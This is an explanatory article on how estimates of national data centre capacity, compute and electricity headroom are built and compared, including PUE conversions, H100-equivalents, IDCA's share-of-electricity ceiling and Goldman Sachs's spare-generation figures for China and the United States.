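# How national data centre headroom and compute capacity are estimated, and how far countries can be compared when some of them disclose little

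## What gigawatts, racks and chip counts measure

A data centre houses servers (computers that process and store data), storage systems and networking equipment, along with the cooling and electrical plant that keeps them running. Think tanks, banks, market trackers and governments publish estimates of how much data centre capacity each country has and how much more it could add. A country's compute footprint is the computing capacity that an analyst attributes to it by location, ownership or use. Its headroom is the further data centre load it could add under a stated limit. Estimates usually give both in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the supply of a million American homes.

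Published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of up to fifteen. Some of that gap comes from a lack of public information about what exists, who owns it and how they use it. But some of it would remain even if every operator disclosed everything, because a gigawatt figure for a single site can describe its grid connection, its building, the computers inside or the electricity those computers use on an average day, and each gives a different number.

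### From the grid connection to the computers

Most data centres take their electricity from the grid, and their operators apply for a maximum power draw. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) calls this maximum the grid interconnection capacity. It covers everything on the site plus design margins, so it tends to be the largest of the capacity figures. How much of it operators use is poorly documented. The report estimates that they use around 50%, because data centres keep redundant supply and need spare capacity for maintenance.

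Facility power is what the whole site can draw at full load, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. A country's installed capacity, the most power that its operating data centres can supply, is normally the sum of facility power over all sites. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, distinguishes installed capacity from "maximum designed capacity" in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Maximum designed capacity is what a building could support if operators filled it with equipment to its design limits. A half-fitted hall has a designed capacity well above its installed capacity, and a tracker that copies the developer's brochure will record the designed capacity.

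IT power is the part that reaches servers, storage and network equipment. Servers take around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, while cooling takes from about 7% at an efficient site to over 30% at an inefficient one. Smith and colleagues use "nameplate capacity" for the IT load that a facility can serve, so their nameplate gigawatts exclude cooling.

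The usual bridge between the building and its computers is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a facility uses divided by the energy its IT equipment uses:

facility power = IT power × PUE

A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. For 2025 the IEA puts the world average at 1.38, with averages of 1.13 for hyperscale sites (the very large ones that companies such as Google and Amazon run), 1.49 for colocation and service-provider sites, which rent out space or computing, and 1.89 for the smaller sites that businesses keep for their own use. The Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) reports an average of 1.52 when every surveyed site counts equally and 1.36 when larger sites get proportional weight. The weighted average is the right one for a national total in gigawatts, since a few huge sites hold much of the capacity.

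The ratio of facility power to computer power also varies by country. The IEA's 2025 values are 1.30 for the United States and 1.47 for China, so a gigawatt of facility power supplies about 770 MW to computers in the United States and 680 MW in China. Estimates differ even for the United States, which is fairly transparent. For 2024, the IEA gives 1.32 and Smith and colleagues give 1.45, a difference of about 10% in facility power for the same stock of machines.

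PUE is an average over a year, but capacity is a maximum, so Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI data centres, uses a "peak PUE", which is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. It expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than the annual average because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Its default peak PUE is 1.2 for hyperscale companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

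### Capacity is not consumption

Electricity statistics come in terawatt-hours (TWh), a quantity of energy; one terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, which gives the conversion to a steady rate:

average draw (GW) = annual TWh × 1,000 / 8,760

load factor = average draw / installed capacity

In the IEA's glossary, "load factor" means average demand divided by *peak* demand, but the agency's tables list the ratio defined above as "capacity factor".

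Data centres run well below their capacity because operators build for peaks, keep spare equipment and fill new halls gradually, and because lightly loaded servers draw less power. By the IEA's figures, data centres worldwide had 114 GW of installed capacity in 2025 and consumed 485 TWh. That is an average draw of about 55 GW, or a load factor of 48%.

Gartner (2026), a market research company, estimates that the world's data centres used 447 TWh in 2025 and had a "power demand" of 104 GW, a term it does not define. A reader who took 104 GW as a continuous draw would calculate 911 TWh for the year, about twice the consumption Gartner reports. Consumption of 447 TWh is an average draw of about 51 GW, or 49% of the stated power demand. The forecast for 2026 (565 TWh and 132 GW) gives the same ratio. Gartner's 104 GW is therefore most likely close to installed capacity, which would make it comparable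 with the IEA's 114 GW rather than with estimates of average draw.

A forecast in terawatt-hours can lead to a much larger headline figure in gigawatts if the headline reports interconnection capacity instead of average draw. Smith and colleagues project that American data centres will consume 649 TWh in 2030. That is an average draw of 74 GW, or 148 GW of interconnection capacity if data centres use 50% of their grid connections on average. They are wary of this conversion because it needs data on average demand, maximum demand, nameplate capacity and requested connections, which nobody has in full.

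### From IT power to chips and work

Gigawatts measure the power going into a data centre. To estimate its computing capacity, analysts convert IT power into a number of AI chips, which requires knowing what else on the site uses power. Epoch AI calculates that, at peak operation, a server in Nvidia's GB200 systems needs 1.53 times the power of its AI chips. Switches and management computers raise that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and losses raise it by another factor of 1.4. The facility therefore needs 2.44 times the power of its AI chips, so about 41% of its peak power reaches them.

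Small differences in what counts as IT equipment change estimates of IT power. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) puts the IT power of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips at 1.31 MW, based on eight-chip servers that each draw up to 10.2 kW. Adding Epoch AI's allowance for equipment outside the servers would raise the estimate to 1.49 MW.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so a count alone is not very useful either. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by that of one H100. Epoch AI uses the 8-bit speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second. China's official statistics instead give total speed in exaflops (EFLOPS), or billions of billions of calculations per second. An EFLOPS figure means little without the number format, because the same chip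 runs faster on shorter numbers.

Racks, the cabinets that hold servers, are the weakest of these units. Chinese statistics count "standard racks" of 2.5 kW each. Based on Epoch AI's server figures, a cabinet with 72 GB200 chips draws about 132 kW, roughly as much as 53 standard racks.

The work done also depends on utilisation, the share of installed equipment in use at a given time. Definitions vary, and Smith and colleagues use the term for a server's average computing intensity as a fraction of its maximum. They assume 80% for servers that train AI models and, by 2030, 20% for servers that answer users' queries, since operators must have enough servers for the busiest hour. They acknowledge that they have little measured data to support either number.

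Electricity does not track work in proportion, because idle servers still draw power. The IEA models a server's draw as

draw = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

Suppose a server's idle power is a fifth of its maximum and its power draw rises linearly with utilisation. A server at 20% utilisation draws 36% of its maximum, and one at 80% draws 84%. The second does four times the work on 2.3 times the electricity. In one of Smith and colleagues' scenarios, raising both idle power and utilisation on servers that answer queries increases American consumption in 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh with no extra chips.

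### A worked example

This example uses a site with 100 MW of IT power and, for simplicity, a PUE of 1.3 as both the annual and the peak value. It assumes a load factor of 70%, because Epoch AI reports that large AI data centres typically average 60–80% of capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs 1,453 watts of IT power, including its share of the server and network, and a GB200 chip needs 2,090 watts and counts as 2.53 H100e.

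| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 100 MW × 1.3 | 130 MW |
| Average draw | 130 MW × 0.70 | 91 MW |
| Electricity in a year | 91 MW × 8,760 hours | 797 GWh, or 0.80 TWh |
| Grid connection, at 50% use | 91 MW / 0.50 | 182 MW |
| Computing capacity, all H100 | 100 MW / 1,453 W | 68,800 chips = 68,800 H100e |
| Computing capacity, all GB200 | 100 MW / 2,090 W × 2.53 | 47,800 chips = 121,000 H100e |

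At the IEA's world-average load factor of 48%, the same site would use 0.55 TWh instead of 0.80. If the "100 MW" in a press release refers to facility power, the IT power is only 77 MW and the site holds about 53,000 H100s. A "100 MW data centre" may therefore contain between 53,000 and 121,000 H100e, depending on whether the figure refers to facility or IT power and which chips are installed. Announcements often omit both facts.

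OpenAI reported 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025 without specifying whether this meant IT power. Epoch AI puts the probability that it did at 90%, partly because the other reading implies a surprisingly low chip count. It therefore estimates the capacity at 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The ratio of compute to power also changes over time at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e for September 2026, and projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100e for the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds and compute would grow to about four and a half times its earlier level, because the new chips do more computation per watt. A country that uses older or less efficient chips will look better in gigawatts than in H100e.

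### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The H100e is a ratio of two data-sheet numbers, so it is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate, but it leaves out a good deal.

The ratio leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. Syed and colleagues describe machine-learning workloads as predominantly memory-bound, which means that chips often wait for data. Two chips with the same peak speed but different memory will have the same H100e, yet may perform very differently when they generate text. The ratio also leaves out networking, so ten thousand chips in one cluster score the same as ten thousand scattered over fifty sites, though only the cluster could easily train one large model. Finally, it counts every chip at its full peak speed, although software determines how much of that speed programmers can reach in practice.

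Comparing chips on 8-bit arithmetic suits training, where Epoch AI believes most leading developers use it. Chips may rank differently for answering queries, where a 4-bit format is more likely. In its data sheets, Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some calculations and doubles the quoted speed, so an analyst who forgets to halve it will get an estimate twice as high as it should be. Chip counts can also be misread, because "GB200" can mean a module with two AI chips or, more often in the industry, one of those chips.

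This matters a good deal for estimates of China's chip stock, which includes both domestic and Nvidia designs, but not much when both sides of a comparison use the same Nvidia hardware.

### Operating, under construction, committed, announced

Even when a gigawatt figure is clearly defined, the capacity may not have been built yet. An operating site has power and runs servers, though perhaps in only some of its halls. At a site under construction, physical work has begun. A committed project has money, permits or a power contract but no building, and an announced one may be only a press release or an application to a grid operator. The last three categories make up the pipeline, and trackers define them differently. Epoch AI includes a planned data centre only if construction has begun and completion looks reasonably likely.

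Without such a filter, a pipeline can exceed the highest demand a grid has ever met. In Texas, the queue of large customers asking for grid connections, about three quarters of them data centres, grew from around 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. The Texas grid's record demand from all users is 85 GW. Most of that queue cannot be built any time soon, and the IEA warns against treating pipelines as forecasts. In smaller markets, one project can outweigh everything else. The Middle East, for example, had 0.4 GW installed in 2025 and a pipeline of almost 10 GW.

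Large sites also open in phases. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would reach full operation eighteen months after its first phase. Companies do not always explain such timetables when they announce a site's final size. Installing chips also takes time. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 and had about 3.4 million running, with the rest bought but not yet installed.

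### Four things called headroom

Analysts use "headroom" for at least four quantities. An invented country helps to show how they differ. It uses 1,000 TWh of electricity a year, including 20 TWh for its 5 GW of data centres.

Some analysts set a ceiling on the share of national electricity that data centres may use, and count the unused share as headroom. The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, ranks countries this way. With a ceiling of 5%, data centres in the invented country could go from using 20 TWh a year to 50 TWh, which at their present load factor means another 7.5 GW of data centres. This estimate depends almost entirely on the ceiling the analyst chooses.

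Power-system analysts instead estimate spare generation by comparing peak demand with firm capacity, the generating capacity a country can rely on at the hour of highest demand. A country with 180 GW of firm capacity and a peak of 170 GW has 10 GW to spare, less the reserve its grid operator requires. This estimate doesn't account for whether power lines can carry the surplus to a data centre.

Property firms use "headroom" to mean unused room in existing buildings, and they measure it by vacancy, the share of space or power that no customer has leased. At 10% vacancy across all 5 GW, the country has 0.5 GW available now. Vacancy is different from low utilisation, because a customer can lease a hall and leave its servers idle.

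Market trackers sometimes treat planned sites as headroom. If developers have announced 12 GW, this method gives the country 12 GW of headroom, even if the grid could never supply it.

The invented country therefore has headroom of 7.5, 10, 0.5 or 12 GW, and no fact about it is in dispute.

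## Headroom as a share of national electricity

IDCA's *Global Data Center Report* (2026) estimates each country's headroom, meaning how far its data centres could expand. According to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*, China has the most at 58.9 GW, followed by India (12.7 GW), Russia (6.7), Japan (5.5), Brazil (4.5), Canada (3.6), South Korea (3.2), Saudi Arabia (2.6), and Iran and Mexico (2.4 each). The United States has more data centres than any other country but is not in the top ten for headroom.

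The headroom figures fit a simple ceiling on data centres' share of national electricity, which doesn't account for spare generating capacity. Computer Weekly, however, describes this headroom as what a country could build without needing significant new electricity generation.

### Average draw under the name of capacity

According to Computer Weekly, the world's data centre "capacity" has reached 67.7 GW, with 29.2 GW in the United States and 8.5 GW in China. IDCA itself calls the world figure a "footprint" and writes that American data centres "consume" 29.2 GW. Its estimates in terawatt-hours settle which reading is right. Storrow's *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (2026) gives them as 256 TWh a year for the United States and 74.4 TWh for China:

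United States: 256 × 1,000 / 8,760 = 29.2 GW

China: 74.4 × 1,000 / 8,760 = 8.5 GW

These gigawatts are therefore average draw and are not comparable with the IEA's 114 GW of installed capacity worldwide. Comparing annual energy use is fairer. A steady 67.7 GW is 593 TWh a year, well above the 2025 estimates from the IEA (485 TWh) and Gartner (447 TWh). IDCA attributes its higher figures for several countries to its inclusion of small and medium-sized businesses' room-sized data centres, which are numerous and inefficient. Its estimate for China, however, is lower than some others.

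The headroom figures are also average draw, so they need converting to installed capacity before they can be compared with a construction pipeline. At the IEA's world-average load factor of 48%, an extra 58.9 GW of average draw would require about 123 GW of installed capacity. At the 60–80% that Epoch AI reports for large AI data centres, it would require 74–98 GW.

### Reconstructing the formula

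IDCA describes an "optimized model" in which socioeconomic conditions are ideal and data centres consume 6.25% of a strong electricity grid that runs on 95% renewable energy. The published headroom figures are consistent with this formula:

headroom = 6.25% × national average draw − present data centre draw

The formula is a reconstruction from the published numbers, not IDCA's own wording. It can be tested because IDCA gives both the present draw of data centres and their share of national electricity for five countries, and dividing the draw by the share gives the national draw.

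| Country | Data centre draw (GW) | Share of national electricity | National average draw (GW) | 6.25% of national draw (GW) | Reconstructed headroom (GW) | Published headroom (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.5 | 0.8% | 1,063 | 66.4 | 57.9 | 58.9 |
| Japan | 1.7 | 1.5% | 113 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| United States | 29.2 | 6% | 487 | 30.4 | 1.2 | outside top ten |
| Germany | 5.5 | 9.5% | 58 | 3.6 | −1.9 | outside top ten |

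The formula is off by no more than 1 GW for China and 0.1 GW for Japan, and rounding in the shares could easily account for both differences. The formula also explains why the United States and Germany are not in the top ten.

India is a weaker test, because Computer Weekly gives data centres' share of its electricity (0.8%) but not how much power they draw. For the formula to produce 12.7 GW, India's average national draw would have to be 233 GW, or about 2,040 TWh a year, and its data centres would have to draw 1.9 GW. Both figures are reasonable for India, but they are only weak evidence for the formula.

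By the same formula, China's estimated headroom of 58.9 GW implies national electricity consumption of about 9,450 TWh. China used 10,368.2 TWh in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The 2024 total was thus around 9,870 TWh, so IDCA probably used a total from before 2024 or a narrower definition of consumption. Using the 2025 total would raise China's headroom to 65.5 GW, an increase of 6.6 GW, which is more than Japan's entire headroom.

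The renewable energy condition seems not to affect the ranking. The reconstruction reproduces the figures for China and Japan from their total electricity supply, including coal and gas. If IDCA had counted only renewable electricity, both countries would have far less headroom.

### Where 6.25% comes from

The ceiling is based on observed resistance to data centres, not on engineering limits. Computer Weekly reports that IDCA treats 6.25% of national electricity as an effective cap for developed countries because data centre consumption at that level correlates very strongly with political action and community opposition that cancel or slow projects. IDCA also identifies a lower threshold of 5%, where public opposition rises significantly and governments move from incentives to regulation. Its chief research officer, Roger Strukhoff, told Storrow that the American share of 6% was a risky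 threshold for developers.

A correlation between opposition and data centres' share of a country's electricity does not establish a maximum share, though opposition plausibly grows as the share rises. Opposition also has other causes. McCarthy notes in *Data centers use more power in the US* that American consumer advocates worry about who will pay for the strain on the grid, and climate advocates worry that new gas plants will meet the demand. Either concern could arise with a share as low as 2% or be settled with one as high as 10%. IDCA's American evidence also includes multi-year waits for power in Northern Virginia, Texas, California and parts of the Midwest, which can come from a shortage of substations as well as from politics.

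Applying the cap outside developed countries also assumes that local resistance limits construction there to a similar degree. Several of the ten countries with the most headroom have political systems in which local protest is much less likely to stop a project the government wants. IDCA's cap may be too low for China if resistance there is weaker, or irrelevant if something else stops construction first. The formula also has no term for chips or money, which is why Russia ranks third and Iran joint ninth.

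Raising the ceiling by one percentage point adds 10.8 GW of headroom in China, which is more than IDCA estimates all Chinese data centres now draw. The table below uses IDCA's figures for present use and the national totals that its published figures imply, and changes only the ceiling. The two higher ceilings are the share of national electricity that Smith and colleagues project for American data centres in 2030 and the share that Irish data centres reached in 2025.

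| Ceiling | China (GW) | Japan (GW) | United States (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.4 | 4.1 | −4.9 |
| 6.25% | 58.9 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| 11.8% | 118.8 | 11.9 | 28.2 |
| 23% | 239.5 | 24.8 | 82.7 |

### Countries that went past the ceiling

Several countries are already above 6.25% on IDCA's own figures, as listed by Computer Weekly. Singapore has the highest share at 19.5%, and Lithuania is next at 11.1%. The Netherlands, Denmark and Ireland are all between 8% and 10%, while Estonia and Luxembourg are only just over the ceiling. IDCA's report describes political and social tension over data centres in Singapore, the Netherlands and other countries close behind them, which could be evidence that building gets harder at 6.25%. However, the headroom formula is valid only if building stops at that level.

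Ireland allows a better test, because its Central Statistics Office (CSO) publishes yearly figures based on electricity meters. Irish data centres used 7,663 of the country's 32,986 metered gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23%. Their share passed IDCA's ceiling of 6.25% between 2016 and 2017. An analyst who applied the ceiling then would have concluded that Ireland had no room left, but data centre consumption has more than quadrupled since. Annual growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 20% in 2023 and 10% in each of the next two years, but by then data centres were using around a fifth of the country's electricity.

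The same series shows a large error in IDCA's data. IDCA puts Ireland's share at 8.2%, barely a third of the metered share. The metered share was 8.2% in 2018, so IDCA may have used an old figure, though the match could be a coincidence.

A difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the gap. The CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025* describes how its statisticians went through about 2.6 million meters. They searched for the names of known operators, checked high consumers in certain business parks and examined every meter above one gigawatt-hour a year. The agency acknowledges that data centres have no agreed definition, but its search would miss most server rooms in ordinary offices. IDCA says it includes these, so IDCA's share ought to be higher. Ireland also discloses far more than China does, so a lack of disclosure can't be the reason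 for this error.

Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, and project that they will use 649 TWh, or 11.8%, in 2030. They work from the bottom up, using shipment data and assumed lifetimes (five years for AI servers) to estimate the stock of equipment in each year, then multiplying that stock by its average power draw and by PUE.

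Their range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5 to 15.3% of American electricity. The low end combines all the assumptions that reduce consumption: 15% fewer AI chips, a lifetime of four years instead of five, and less intensive use of the servers that train models. Even this low estimate is one and a half times IDCA's ceiling.

Some of Smith and colleagues' assumptions probably push their central estimate up. For lack of better data, they count every custom AI chip in the worldwide total as if it went to the United States, although Google, for example, runs some of its own chips in Europe and Asia. Forecasts of chip shipments are also unstable. Recent ones for 2030 are as much as half of earlier ones, partly because analysts now expect fewer but more powerful chips. But lower projections also exceed the ceiling. The IEA's forecast from early 2025, which they cite as a low one, was about 430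 TWh, or around 8% of national electricity demand if other demand is as they assume.

None of this refutes IDCA, because Smith and colleagues do not model regulation or the availability of grid power. They project what the expected chips would consume if nothing outside the industry limited their use, whereas IDCA assumes that something will. The two can be compared in 2030. If data centres stay at 6.25% of national electricity and other users consume as much as Smith and colleagues assume, American data centres will use about 320 TWh, half of the central estimate. That would mean that a very large number of chips were left in warehouses, sent abroad or never shipped from the factory.

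### How errors in present use change the result

IDCA's report and Computer Weekly's account of its league table give different shares for the same countries. Germany is at 9.5% in one and 6.1% in the other, the UK at 5.8% and 3.6%, and Japan at 1.5% and 1.2%. IDCA's text puts Switzerland above 9%, but the league table, which runs down to 6%, doesn't include it. Lithuania is second in the table with 11.1%, while the text describes it as approaching 9%. The most likely explanation is that the table and the text use data from different years or different definitions.

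For the UK, IDCA's 2.0 GW fits the 5.8% share, not the 3.6% share. That draw is 17.5 TWh a year, which would be 5.8% of national consumption of about 302 TWh, or 3.6% of 487 TWh. The UK generated less than 313 TWh in 2025, according to the Energy Institute figures that McCarthy reports, and imports could not plausibly have raised consumption to 487 TWh. Japan's headroom of 5.5 GW likewise fits only the 1.5% share, since 1.2% would give about 7.2 GW.

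Whether Germany has any headroom depends on which figure is used for data centres' share of national electricity consumption. With national consumption of about 507 TWh, Germany is 1.9 GW over the ceiling if the share is 9.5% and 0.1 GW under it if the share is 6.1%.

The American estimate is just as fragile. IDCA's "6%" could be rounded from anything between 5.5% and 6.5%, which would put headroom anywhere from 4.0 GW to −1.1 GW. Other counts widen the range. With the 2024 figures from Smith and colleagues, the United States would have had 7.2 GW of headroom that year. According to McCarthy, the Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes an annual energy review, estimates that American data centres used nearly 313 TWh in 2025. That is about 7.3% of the national total implied by IDCA's figures, which would put headroom at −5.3 GW. Some of this difference is a year's growth, but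 the analysts also disagree about how much electricity data centres use.

China's headroom estimate is not very sensitive to error in its least certain input, the power its data centres already draw. IDCA puts this at 8.5 GW but says the figure is uncertain because the government, the major vendors and the utilities lack transparency. It has raised the figure by a couple of gigawatts since 2025. If the true draw were twice that, at 17 GW, headroom would fall by 14%, from 58.9 GW to 50.4 GW. For headroom to disappear, Chinese data centres would have to draw 67.4 GW already, about eight times IDCA's estimate.

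An official figure suggests that IDCA's estimate is less than half the true value. At a meeting in May, the National Energy Administration, the government's energy regulator, said that computing centres used 170 TWh in 2025, or 1.6% of the national total (Liao, 2026, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, "Computing centres nationwide used 170 billion kWh last year"). That is an average draw of 19.4 GW. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* gives a share of 1.2%, which works out at around 124 TWh, or 14.2 GW. "Computing centres" may not cover exactly the same sites as "data centres" in the other two estimates.

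With China's actual electricity consumption in 2025, these three estimates of present use give similar headroom:

| Estimate of present use | Average draw (GW) | Headroom at 6.25% (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| IDCA | 8.5 | 65.5 |
| Rystad Energy | 14.2 | 59.8 |
| National Energy Administration | 19.4 | 54.6 |

IDCA's published 58.9 GW falls inside this range because its low estimate of data centre use and its low total for national electricity partly cancel out. The result is robust to undercounting data centres only because almost all of it comes from taking 6.25% of China's very large electricity consumption. A country with the same consumption and no data centres would have 74 GW of headroom.

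### Using a share of electricity in a forecast

The ceiling rises as a country's electricity use grows, so a country could add more than today's headroom by 2030. Liao reports that the National Energy Administration expects Chinese computing to use 800 TWh in 2030, about 6% of the national total, which implies total consumption of around 13,300 TWh. Computing would then draw an average of 91 GW, 72 GW more than in 2025. China would thus add more than the 58.9 GW of headroom IDCA gives it and still be below the 6.25% ceiling.

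Rystad Energy expects a far smaller build-out, with data centres using 2.3% of Chinese electricity by 2030, or about 290 TWh on its forecast of overall demand. The official projection is 2.8 times as high. Both are within IDCA's ceiling, so the headroom figure cannot help a forecaster choose between them. However, it shows that national electricity consumption is unlikely to determine whether China's build-out is small or large, which would also hold at a ceiling of 5%.

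For the United States, the ceiling does distinguish between the forecasts, but only if it holds, and the Energy Institute's count suggests that the country has already passed it. It would be safer to treat a share of 5 or 6% as a sign that delays and cancellations will become more common than as the point where growth ends. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) projects that data centres will use 7% of the world's electricity by 2035, which would put the global average above a ceiling that IDCA applies to individual countries. It also finds that developers are responding to slow grid connections by planning their own gas-fired plants, which remove the wait for the grid but still leave them facing local opposition.

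A national share also averages over places with very different conditions. IDCA ranks China first in the world for headroom, but in the part of northern Hebei served by the grid operator State Grid Jibei, data centres already take more than 10% of the electricity, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*. Wang Zesen, of the operator's research institute, says that connecting a computing project to a high-voltage substation there takes at least three to five years.

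## Headroom as spare generation and grid capacity

Unlike IDCA, power-system planners estimate headroom from the hour of the year when demand is highest:

headroom = firm capacity − peak demand − reserve

To get firm capacity, a planner multiplies each plant's nameplate capacity (its maximum output) by the share that the grid can count on in that hour. This share is high for a coal plant but zero for a solar farm after sunset. Planners usually express the gap between firm capacity and peak demand as a percentage of the peak, called the reserve margin. This reserve covers breakdowns and unusual weather. Grids typically aim for a margin of at least 15%, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. The invented country with 180 GW of firm capacity and a peak of 170 GW has 10 GW to spare, a margin of only about 6%. A 15% margin would require 25.5 GW, so the country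 is 15.5 GW short of that target.

New data centres need a reserve of their own, so the largest steady load that a grid can add is

largest new load = firm capacity / (1 + target margin) − peak demand

### Goldman Sachs's 400 GW

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from a Goldman Sachs research note of November 2025. Murtaugh's *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US in AI Race* (2025) reports that the bank expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, triple the expected needs of all the world's data centres. In the United States, the bank found that eight of 13 regional grids were already at or below the critical level of spare capacity. Wallstreetcn's *Electricity changes the AI competition landscape!* (2025) adds that Goldman measures "effective" reserve capacity, that the 400 GW is 25% of China's peak demand, and that the critical level is a margin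 of 15%. The American margin fell from 26% to 19% in five years.

Goldman's spare capacity is therefore the gap between firm capacity and peak demand, including the reserve that a grid has to keep. If 400 GW is 25% of the peak, the peak is 1,600 GW and firm capacity is 2,000 GW. A 15% reserve on the existing peak uses 240 GW of the gap, and because new load needs the same reserve, the most that can be added is 139 GW. That is about a third of the 400 GW, though still more than the 120 GW that Goldman expected the world's data centres to need in 2030.

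By the same definition, the United States also has a lot of "spare" capacity. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts American data centres at 31 GW and 4.1% of peak summer demand in 2025, which implies a peak of about 756 GW. A 19% margin over that peak is 144 GW, of which new load could use only 26 GW. The fair comparison is between China's 400 GW and America's 144 GW, or between China's 139 GW and America's 26 GW, although the Chinese figures are for 2030 and the American ones for 2025. Goldman expects the American margin to fall below 15% by 2030, which would leave no room for new load.

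Neither press account gives the discounts that Goldman applied to coal, solar and wind, but the totals show that they must be steep. China had 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, including 1,840 GW of wind and solar, and plans to add 1,500 GW by 2030. Firm capacity of 2,000 GW would be 37% of the planned total, and slightly less than the 2,050 GW of coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and other capacity that China already had in 2025.

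The implied peak of 1,600 GW is harder to accept. China's consumption averaged 1,184 GW in 2025, and growth of 5% a year would raise that to about 1,510 GW by 2030. The peak would then be only 6% above the average, an extraordinarily small gap for any large grid. If average demand is 80% of the peak, a 1,600 GW peak implies consumption growth of about 1.6% a year, far below what the Chinese government expects. Goldman may define the peak differently, or the published figures may be loosely rounded. The choice of peak matters because headroom is a small difference between two large numbers. With a peak of 1,800 GW and the same firm capacity, China's margin would be 11%, leaving no headroom under a 15% rule.

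The comparison with the world's data centres is also out of date. Goldman now forecasts that American data centres alone will draw 66 GW in 2027, more than half of what it had previously forecast for the whole world in 2030.

### What a year of construction adds

A cruder but more widely repeated comparison is how much generating capacity each country builds in a year. Rui Ma, founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, repeats the usual figures, which are that the United States added 51 GW in 2024 and China added 429 GW. OpenAI has cited the difference in urging the White House to add 100 GW a year. It also warns of an "electron gap" with China, as Yew and Wen reported in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (2026).

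Newer official data make the gap wider. China added 315.07 GW of solar and 119.33 GW of wind in 2025, and its total capacity rose by 16.1% to 3.89 TW, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). The total therefore grew by about 539 GW, of which around 105 GW was neither solar nor wind. The American total for 2025 was 53 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high in 2026*. (China's wind and solar additions alone came to 434 GW in 2025, easily confused with the 429 GW of all types for 2024.)

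These are nameplate figures. Wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22% of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). With total generation of 10,600 TWh, their 1,840 GW of capacity produced an average of about 266 GW, or 14% of nameplate. Even the average is a poor guide to the peak hour, when solar output might be well above it or zero.

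The table below converts 2025 additions into firm capacity for a peak that falls after dark. The percentages are illustrative assumptions, since planners calculate their own for each grid. The American figures for solar (27.2 GW) and batteries (15 GW) come from Enerdata, and the figure for wind (6.2 GW) comes from North American Clean Energy.

| Type | China, added (GW) | US, added (GW) | Assumed firm share | China, firm (GW) | US, firm (GW) |
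|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315.1 | 27.2 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wind | 119.3 | 6.2 | 15% | 17.9 | 0.9 |
| Batteries | not listed | 15.0 | 60% | – | 9.0 |
| Coal, gas, nuclear, hydro and other | 105 | 4.6 | 85% | 89.3 | 3.9 |
| Total | 539 | 53 | | 107 | 14 |

China's 539 GW falls to 107 GW and the American 53 GW to 14 GW. If demand peaked on a sunny afternoon and solar were credited at 30% of its capacity, the totals would be 202 GW and 22 GW. China's lead is therefore between eight and nine to one instead of ten to one. The popular comparison gets the ratio roughly right, but it overstates the load either country could serve with what it built several times over.

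It also leaves out growth in demand from everyone else. Chinese consumption rose by about 494 TWh in 2025, an average of 56 GW. Meeting that growth with a 15% reserve takes 65 GW of the 107 GW, leaving 42 GW. The remainder is smaller if peak demand rose by more gigawatts than average demand, as it normally does. In the United States, retirements must also be subtracted, because the 53 GW counts only new plants. Wallstreetcn reports that Goldman attributes the tightening there partly to planned coal closures that new gas and renewable plants do not offset.

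American developers plan to add a record 86 GW of capacity in 2026, but about half is solar and only 6.3 GW is gas. On the same assumptions, the new capacity would supply roughly 22 GW on a dark evening. Goldman forecasts that data centre demand will grow by 10 GW in 2026 and 25 GW in 2027.

### Room for loads that can be cut

All of this assumes that a data centre draws power in the peak hour. *Rethinking Load Growth*, by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) at Duke University, estimates how much new load American grids could take if new customers agreed to cut their use briefly. Grids have to be big enough for a few extreme hours, and the capacity built for those hours is mostly idle the rest of the time. In the 22 grid areas the paper covers, average demand was between 43% and 61% of the peak.

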